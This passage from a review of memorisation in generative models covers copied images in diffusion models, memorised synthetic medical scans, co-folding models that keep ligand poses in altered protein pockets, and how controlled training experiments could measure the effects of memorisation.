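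Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that memorised images have no specific location. For one image, they started from 100 random embeddings and found a working trigger every time. The triggers were at least as widely scattered as their starting points. The network's internal activity differed about as much between two of these triggers as between captions for different memorised images. The weights Wanda selected for two of these triggers overlapped by less than 60 per cent in most layers. NeMo appeared more consistent, partly because they scored a layer as full agreement if NeMo found nothing there.

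These results are strong evidence that NeMo and Wanda don't reliably find stored images. They are weaker evidence that the images are not stored in a specific location, because many triggers could reach the same stored information by different routes, and both methods choose weights by their activity, which depends on the route. Removing ten times as many weights with Wanda did delete the images but badly damaged the model's other output.

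Retraining all the weights worked. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for new triggers and trained the model to respond to them with pictures that had similar content but different details. After five passes, adjusted embeddings recovered 2 per cent of the images from v1.4 and 6 per cent from v2.0. The standard measure of image quality improved slightly for v1.4. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights with LoRA, the images remained.

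Language models behave much the same way. Huang and colleagues found that shifted prompts could recover passages after attempts to remove them, and that reciting memorised text used much of the same machinery as producing ordinary text. The side effects of removal may differ, though. Merullo and colleagues' edit made a language model forget facts, while retraining removed the copied images with no measured loss of quality. This may be because many different pictures can satisfy a request for a wave, whereas a question about a birthday has only one right answer. The retraining also gave the image model a suitable replacement for each memory, which Merullo and colleagues' edit did not.

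Finding the copied part of an image is easier than finding the weights that produced it. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that copied regions attend unusually strongly to the last token of the prompt in the final step of generation. An auditor can use this pattern to choose which part of an image to compare with the training data, but it doesn't explain how the model stores that part.

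### Synthetic medical images

Copying matters more when people use a generator because they need new images. Hospitals often cannot share patients' scans, so researchers hope to share synthetic ones or use them as extra training data. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many synthetic scans are copies. It cites a 2023 study by Dar and colleagues in which diffusion models memorised up to 59 per cent of their training images under some conditions. In later work on several kinds of scan, Dar and colleagues identified over 37 per cent of patient records as memorised and nearly 70 per cent of the generated images as copies of patients' scans.

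If 70 per cent of 1,000 synthetic scans are copies of training scans, the set contains at most 300 new examples. Adding all 1,000 to the original scans mostly gives extra weight to the patients whose scans were copied. The shortage of new examples may be worst for rare conditions, where doctors have most use for them. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that generators are more likely to memorise under-represented classes when the data are severely imbalanced.

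These figures measure copying, but not how much accuracy a diagnostic system loses when it trains on the copies. Small, uniform datasets make copying more likely and also limit the variety that any generator can learn, so memorisation and a lack of data may both contribute when a generator produces repetitive scans.

The copies are difficult to count because two scans of one brain can differ in position, brightness and noise, and software trained on everyday photographs rates different people's brains as similar. Scardace and colleagues developed DeepSSIM++, a network that learns to approximate a standard measure of structural similarity without needing the scans to line up. They tested it on two-dimensional brain scans using F1, a score that is high only when a detector finds most of the copies and raises few false alarms. Averaged over the categories of similarity, DeepSSIM++ scored 33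 percentage points higher than existing methods on well-aligned scans and 46 points higher on scans with realistic distortions.

With differences this large, a study's estimate of copying may depend heavily on its detector. Image quality also affects the estimate. Dar and colleagues found that other types of generator also reproduced patients' scans, but the copies were harder to recognise because the images were poorer. In a comparison, the generator with better images could therefore look worse at protecting patients, even if both have memorised the same amount.

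### Proteins with altered binding sites

Molecular generators allow a stricter test of reliability, because physics limits which outputs can be right. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and its position in the pocket is its pose. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 use diffusion to predict the positions of the atoms in a protein and ligand bound together, given the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are on average within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions.

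Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested the models on binding pockets altered to no longer suit the ligand. They began with a pair from the models' training data, the human protein CDK2 and the molecule it binds, ATP, which carries energy in cells. In three separate tests, they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which removes the side chains that hold the ligand; with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky groups; and with amino acids that differ greatly from the originals in size and polarity.

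AlphaFold 3 and three similar models all kept ATP in nearly the same pose after the glycine change. After the other two changes, they still mostly placed it in or near the old pocket, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms. Masters and colleagues then applied the changes to 285 other complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed the same. Even among predictions with confidence scores above 80, 42 to 52 per cent kept the original pose, compared with 78 per cent before the changes.

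They checked their expectations with physical simulations, which estimate how often the ligand would stay in the pocket.

| CDK2 pocket | Time ATP stays bound (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 61 |
| Glycine | 42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0 |

The glycine result is therefore weak evidence of an error, because ATP might well stay in the emptied pocket. The other two changes give much stronger evidence.

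In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to weaken its binding. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, the glucose still stayed bound 81 per cent of the time after the first addition, and this figure fell to 6 per cent only after the second. Chai-1 may simply have been too sensitive, while AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out more gradually.

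The binding-site tests resemble the altered riddles, but they give weaker evidence of memorisation. Three of the four models also failed on MEK1, a protein-ligand complex that was not in their training data, though related proteins may have been. Masters and colleagues found no correlation between a model's sensitivity to the changes and the number of relevant training examples. In *The Riddle Riddle*, by contrast, language models that recalled a riddle better were more likely to fail on its look-alike.

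Masters and colleagues suggest another cause. Most co-folding models also receive related sequences and known structures that a search program retrieves from databases. Changing 11 amino acids in a long protein will probably bring back the same results, so much of the model's input stays the same. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model given an altered riddle. Co-folding models also have to place the ligand somewhere, and can indicate uncertainty only through a low confidence score.

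### Accuracy far from the training data

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, left the molecules unaltered and looked at how accuracy varied with similarity to the training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, which first appeared in 2025, has 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the four models they tested. They scored each complex against its closest match in the training data:

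similarity = share of the pocket that matches × overlap between the ligands' poses

If 80 per cent of the pocket matches and the poses overlap by 60 per cent, the similarity is 48 per cent. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. In the least similar group, with similarity below 20 per cent, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time, according to Isomorphic Labs figures reported by Clinical Laboratory International.

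To test whether the unfamiliar complexes were harder for any method, Škrinjar and colleagues used docking software, which fits a ligand into a given pocket using physics-based scores. When they gave it the protein's true shape, it did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. This is a better control for difficulty than most studies of altered puzzles have. It doesn't show that docking is better in practice, because a chemist with a new complex doesn't know the protein's true shape.

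Škrinjar and colleagues also tested a method that took the most similar complex in the training data and placed the new ligand where the old one had been. On familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they judged only the ligand's position. They conclude that the models largely memorise poses. The result shows that memorised poses would be enough for many of the correct answers, but not that AlphaFold 3 gets them that way. The comparison also favoured copying, because they used the true answer to choose the training complex to copy. A model that had learned general rules from limited data would also do best on complexes similar to its training examples.

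More training data did not obviously help. Boltz-2 trained on about two more years of structures than Boltz-1, but its accuracy fell in much the same way as complexes became less similar to the training data. Another version, Boltz-1x, which uses physical rules to correct impossible arrangements of atoms, produced far more plausible structures, but they were no more accurate on unfamiliar complexes. All the models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand was common in the training data, often in many different proteins. This resembles the language model results in which varied examples teach a model something more general than one example can.

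PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, also has a problem similar to contamination. AlphaFold 3 scores about 81 per cent on it when it isn't given the location of the binding pocket, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the test complexes are more than 50 per cent similar to the training data. The score could therefore mislead a chemist who works on new kinds of target even if none of the test complexes were in the training set, so removing exact duplicates would not fix the problem.

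When each group had equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, confidence scores distinguished them about as well for unfamiliar complexes as for familiar ones. By contrast, the confidence scores of the over-memorised language model that Ruan and colleagues studied got worse on unfamiliar inputs. Boltz-1's scores classified predictions correctly 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the other models' scores did so less than 75 per cent of the time. But the best cut-off ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so a user cannot apply the same one to every model.

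According to Škrinjar and colleagues, Protenix's developers are the only ones among the four models' developers to list memorisation as an expected limitation. Others have since adopted the benchmark. Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, says its newer system, IsoDDE, can predict complexes far from its training data. Clinical Laboratory International reports that IsoDDE has a 50 per cent success rate in the least similar group. The figure comes from the company's own report, and the group is small, with 76 complexes in the version of the benchmark described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page. Still, a gain of 27 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, so the failure on unfamiliar complexes may not be a permanent limit of this kind of model.

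Co-folding models can also be useful despite memorisation. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compared AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 with docking software on several targets, including the protein Mac1. The paper's reviewers judged co-folding better than docking at predicting poses for known ligands, but worse at choosing which molecules to test.

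The chemist Pat Walters is more cautious. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, he notes that two other recent systems, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, still lose accuracy on unfamiliar complexes. He also tested Boltz-2 on ligands that bind away from a protein's usual pocket. It put most of them in the usual pocket, typically 10 to 20 ångströms from where they belong. The public database of structures has hundreds of ligands in usual pockets and only a few in the alternative sites, and Walters suggests that the common cases may overwhelm the rare ones. This resembles Memo Trap, where a familiar saying overrides the instruction to end it differently. But the bias in the protein case comes from hundreds of different structures, so the model may have learned a general pattern too well without memorising any one of them.

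## How could the effects be tested?

In most of the evidence so far, memorisation changed together with something else. Ruan and colleagues' over-memorised model had also trained for longer, and the riddles that language models recall best are probably the most famous ones. A better study would measure

effect of memorisation = average outcome with more memorisation − average outcome with less

while the training data, the computation and the model's general ability stay the same. The outcome might be accuracy on reworded questions, the size of an explanation or the rate of false answers.

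Experimenters can hold the data and the computation constant across models, but not general ability, because memorisation may change it. If storing passages uses up capacity, a model that memorises more will be less able in general, and comparing only models of equal ability would exclude the models that show this harm. Experimenters should instead measure general ability on unrelated tasks and report it as a result. If the models are equally able, general ability can't explain a difference in robustness between them.

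### Inserting chosen texts

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of language models for experiments of this kind. The eight core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted texts such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. Most of these texts were randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

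Because the assignment is random, a question that appeared 64 times is on average no easier or more famous than one left out. The same model answers both, so computation and general ability are also the same. Comparing answers within one model is therefore the cleanest way to find out how memorising a question affects the model's answers to it and its variants.

One result resembles the failures on altered riddles. It comes from WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences with a blank, where a small change reverses the answer. In an invented example, "The key didn't fit the lock because the ___ was too big" needs "key", while "too small" needs "lock". Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair they used. The models then did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. The inserted sentences were chosen at random, so fame and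 difficulty can't easily explain this. Changing only the format also did harm. When a question had been inserted as multiple choice but was tested as fill-in-the-blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

This is some of the best evidence that memorising a question can worsen a model's answers to related questions, but it comes from one kind of two-option question, and Wei and colleagues trained only one model for each condition. On other tests, memorising questions mostly had no effect on answers to unseen ones.

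Inserting more copies gives the model more practice with the content as well as the wording. One remedy is to replace the copies with paraphrases, which keeps the facts and the number of exposures constant. Wei and colleagues did this for the biographies, and the 8-billion-parameter model then recalled details from a person's name alone more accurately than the model trained on many exact copies. When the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, the paraphrase model was less accurate, at 89 per cent against 100. But varied wording may teach a fact better, so a difference between the two models could reflect that benefit even if memorisation did no harm.

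Changing the order of the training text is a better remedy. Wei and colleagues trained six further models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts during only part of the training. The finished model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained with copies throughout. The first-quarter and last-quarter models were trained on the same documents, with the same number of copies and the same amount of computation, so comparing them comes very close to isolating the effect of memorisation. Recent text may also make the model more used to a particular question format, which a researcher can check using questions in that format that were not inserted into the training text.

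Wei and colleagues made a mistake when they designed the Hubble experiment. Many items in ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, share their first sentence. They assigned the items individually, so versions of the same sentence were inserted different numbers of times. The models with inserted texts got more than half of the supposedly unseen items right, while those without them got almost none right. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how training set size affects memorisation. Researchers should therefore assign each family of related questions as a group.

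### Changing how the model stores text

Other methods keep the training text the same but change how the model learns from it. Memory Dial, for example, changes the training loss. This affects all the training text and, as Zhang and Emami acknowledge, can only add to the usual pressure to memorise.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, reserved some neurons for memorised text. Each training passage has an identifier that determines which of the reserved neurons are active, so a repeated passage always uses the same ones. The remaining neurons are active for every passage. Training on other passages tends to erase a passage's details from these shared neurons, but the details survive in its reserved neurons, which other passages change less often. After training, a researcher can switch the reserved neurons off.

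In a small test, Ghosal and colleagues repeated each of 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 stories that appeared once. A normally trained model had almost no error on the repeated stories. With its reserved neurons switched off, the new model had about two-thirds as much error on these stories as a model that had not memorised them. It predicted new stories about as well as the normally trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and new text. The method therefore reduces memorisation a lot but leaves some in the shared neurons.

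Switching neurons off also gives the model less to compute with. A fairer comparison would keep the number of active neurons constant by testing each question twice, once with the neurons reserved for its own passage switched on and once with those reserved for an unrelated passage switched on instead.

A simpler version of the idea failed. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated passages change only one group of neurons and all other text change only the rest. The model was worse at predicting new text even with every neuron active. Switching off the neurons reserved for repeated passages made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them, and this damage grew as training went on. A researcher who used this method might wrongly conclude from the damage that memorisation had been helping.

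Memorisation can also be suppressed during training. Becker and colleagues penalised image classifiers for keeping information that identified individual images. As a control, which any such study should copy, they reassigned the random labels at every pass through the data, so the network had nothing to memorise but the penalty still disturbed its training. The penalty then did not improve accuracy on new images, which suggests that the gain it produced with fixed labels came from reduced memorisation.

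When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last layer, memorisation fell there but rose in layers 2 to 6. When they tested it on a text classifier that sorted Yahoo! Answers questions by topic, memorisation fell in every layer, but test accuracy did not improve. Nobody has shown that the method works for models that generate text, which have to predict thousands of tokens instead of one label.

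Their results on deliberate attacks show why tests of robustness also have to measure general ability. The penalty raised the image classifier's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points under three kinds of attack and under random noise. But it also raised accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 points, so the network may have become slightly better overall without becoming more robust.

Editing the weights after training avoids differences between training runs, but an edit such as the curvature-based one also removes specialised mechanisms that aren't memorisation. Ghosal and colleagues found that removing memorised strings of random tokens damaged the model less than removing memorised stories. An experiment that used only random strings would therefore underestimate the damage done by removing ordinary text.

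Changing the order of the training text has the fewest side effects of these methods. The reserved neurons would make a good second test because their likely side effects are different. If both methods gave the same result, the side effects of either one would be unlikely to explain it.

### What to measure

To avoid circularity, the measure of memorisation should not depend on any of the outcomes. Probabilistic extraction of the questions in their original wording would meet this condition, and the uninserted questions could serve as matched controls. Each inserted question should appear enough times for the test to detect it. For Hubble's largest model, the standard tests could barely distinguish a passage inserted once from one never inserted, but were almost always right about passages inserted 64 times.

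For robustness, the main outcome should be accuracy on changed questions, compared between a model that has memorised the originals and one that has memorised little. The fall in accuracy when questions are reworded can mislead. For example, the model that has memorised little might get 75 per cent of the original questions and 73 per cent of the reworded ones right, while the other gets 95 and 78 per cent. The fall is 17 points instead of 2 for the model that has memorised the questions, yet that model is better on both versions. Some changes should preserve the correct answer, and others should alter it so that the memorised answer is wrong. New questions from other sources would show whether any effect extends beyond the memorised material.

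For interpretability, a researcher can look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour, often called a circuit. Its faithfulness is

(score of the circuit alone − score with everything disabled) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with everything disabled)

If the whole model favours the right answer by 5 points, the disabled model by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 90 per cent. The researcher should find the fewest components that reach 90 per cent in each model, using the same search method and testing on questions left out of the search. She should also do this for large sets of questions. A single memorised answer might use 20 components, but 100 answers that share none would use 2,000, while a general mechanism might use 150 for all 100 questions.

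Reliability needs several measures. Researchers should score calibration before and after making a single adjustment to each model's confidence, fitted on separate questions. If the adjustment removes the difference between two models, one of them was simply more confident about everything. The share of questions that a model gets right in every wording is a better measure of consistency than agreement between repeated answers, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer would get a perfect score for agreement. To test factual reliability, researchers could ask for the birthdays of invented people, some of whom were in the training data, and count right answers, false answers and abstentions separately.

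### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains models with 1 billion parameters on either 50 or 100 billion tokens. She writes 6,000 four-option questions and inserts a random 3,000 of them, with their answers, 64 times each. All the copies appear in the first quarter of training for half of the models and in the last quarter for the other half. At 50 tokens each, the copies take up 9.6 million tokens, or about 0.01 per cent of the longer training run. She would use a pilot study to adjust the number of copies so that late insertion produces about the same memorisation at both training lengths.

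Every question also has a reworded version with the same answer and an altered version with a different one. The researcher scores three groups separately:

- The inserted questions in their original wording show whether the models memorised them and how far this would inflate a test score.
- The reworded and altered versions of those questions show whether memorisation helps or harms on related material.
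- The 3,000 uninserted questions, with their own reworded and altered versions, and tests of other abilities show whether anything changed on unrelated material.

The results for altered versions of the inserted questions might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Accuracy on altered questions (%) | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early insertion, little memorised | 71 | 75 |
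| Late insertion, much memorised | 69 | 73 |

Late insertion lowers accuracy by 2 points at both training lengths, and longer training raises it by 4. A researcher who had only the top-left and bottom-right models would see accuracy rise from 71 to 73 per cent and might conclude that memorisation helps. If accuracy also fell by 2 points on altered versions of the uninserted questions, the cause would have to be something broader than the memorised answers.

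### How many questions and how many models

Effects of 2 points are easy to miss. Suppose accuracy is 75 per cent in one group of questions and 73 per cent in the other, and the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the groups contain different questions, she needs

questions per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.27) ÷ 0.02²

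which is about 7,550. (Using 0.75 × 0.25 for both groups gives about 7,360.) This is the number for a comparison within one model, where each question is either inserted or left out. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 examples at each of the two lowest numbers of copies. With 1,000 in each group, the smallest fall that a researcher could reliably detect from 75 per cent is between 5 and 6 points.

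When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong provide information about the difference:

questions needed ≈ (1.960 + 0.842)² × share that only one model gets right ÷ 0.02²

If that share is 15 per cent, about 2,950 questions are enough, which is why the example has 3,000 in each set. If the two models' answers were unrelated, the share would be 38.5 per cent and the formula would again give about 7,550. Ten rewordings each of 300 questions don't count as 3,000 separate questions, because a model that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

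Adding questions doesn't remove the differences between training runs, however. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines the random choices, such as the initial weights. Biderman and colleagues point out that even broad findings about a model can change with the seed. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run of each kind and 2,950 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.71² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.6 points, so the test would often miss a real fall of 2 points. With unlimited questions, the standard error would still be 1.4 points.

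Wei and colleagues report that the inserted texts caused no general loss of ability in the Hubble models. On ARC-Easy, the smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 67 per cent with the inserted texts and 69 per cent without them, while at 500 billion tokens both versions scored 72 per cent. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear whether the texts or the random seed caused the 2-point difference at 100 billion tokens.

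If scores vary by 1 point between seeds and there are plenty of questions, five runs of each kind give just under an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point fall, and six give about 88 per cent. Six runs for each of the four cells in the table make 24 in total. Averaging over the two training lengths gives 12 runs for each level of memorisation, which leaves some margin for error from using a limited number of questions. Using the same seeds for early and late insertion may reduce the noise further. Testing whether memorisation does more harm after longer training takes about four times as many runs for an effect of the same size.

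Wei and colleagues used 1,130 hours on a graphics processor to train one of the smaller models on 100 billion tokens. If the shorter runs take half as long, training all 24 models would take about 20,000 hours, or a tenth of what the Hubble project used. If the models had 8 billion parameters each, training them would take about 137,000 hours.

Studies of circuits also need repeated training runs. Biderman and colleagues note that most of these studies examine a single model, and that different runs can produce different internal mechanisms. A larger circuit in one memorising model is therefore weak evidence that memorisation makes models harder to interpret.

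### Deciding in advance what would count

The researcher should say before training which results would count as harm, benefit or no effect. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect would support harm if it were entirely below zero, and benefit if it were entirely above. To claim that any effect is too small to matter, she needs an interval that lies within a narrow range, such as −2 to +2 points. An interval from −3 to +1 would be inconclusive, although people often report such results as showing no effect.

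A researcher testing the effects of memorisation should choose one main outcome, such as accuracy on altered questions. If she tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level and memorisation affects none of them, she has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

If stored answers do harm, the model should be less accurate on altered versions of the inserted questions, most of the extra errors should match the stored answer, and accuracy on uninserted questions should not fall by a similar amount. If accuracy and calibration also got worse on unrelated material, that would support the stronger claim that memorisation damages the model as a whole. Memorisation would harm interpretability if equally faithful explanations needed more components in most of the runs. It would improve reliability if the model gave fewer false answers about the inserted people and no more false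 answers about anyone else.

The results could also be mixed, and calling the model simply brittle or robust would then hide the difference. For example, memorisation might raise accuracy on reworded questions by 5 points and lower it on altered ones by 20. It would then reduce a user's overall accuracy if more than a fifth of her questions were altered versions of familiar ones, and increase it if fewer were.

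A null result on unrelated material could be misleading, because text that makes up 0.01 per cent of the training data may be too little to use up much capacity. Hernandez and colleagues found damage to models' ability to copy text when repeated text made up 3 per cent. To test whether memorisation crowds out other abilities, the researcher would have to rerun the experiment with a few per cent of repeated text.

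### From small models to large ones

Even a clear result from such models might not hold for the largest ones. In the Hubble experiments, larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it, but training on more tokens weakened memorisation when the number of copies stayed the same. The most capable models have both more parameters and more training data, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which partly trained versions of a large model predicted how much the finished model would memorise better than a smaller model did.

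Small models also lack some of the abilities that memorisation might harm. Hubble's smaller model scored 24.9 per cent on MMLU after training on 100 billion tokens, which is no better than guessing. Researchers could not use it to test whether memorisation spoils long reasoning or makes a chain of thought less faithful. These models have also not been further trained to behave as assistants. Such training might make a model check a stored answer against the question, or rely on that answer more.

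A company could run part of the experiment while training a large model. It could write about 15,100 new questions, insert a random half of them into the training data, and later compare the model's accuracy on altered versions of the two halves. With 64 copies of each inserted question, the added text would be less than 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The model may not memorise text that diluted, so the company might have to use more copies or place them near the end of training. The company could use this one model to find out whether memorised questions harm answers to related ones. To find out whether memorisation harms the model's other abilities, it would have to train at least one more large model without the inserted questions, and probably several.
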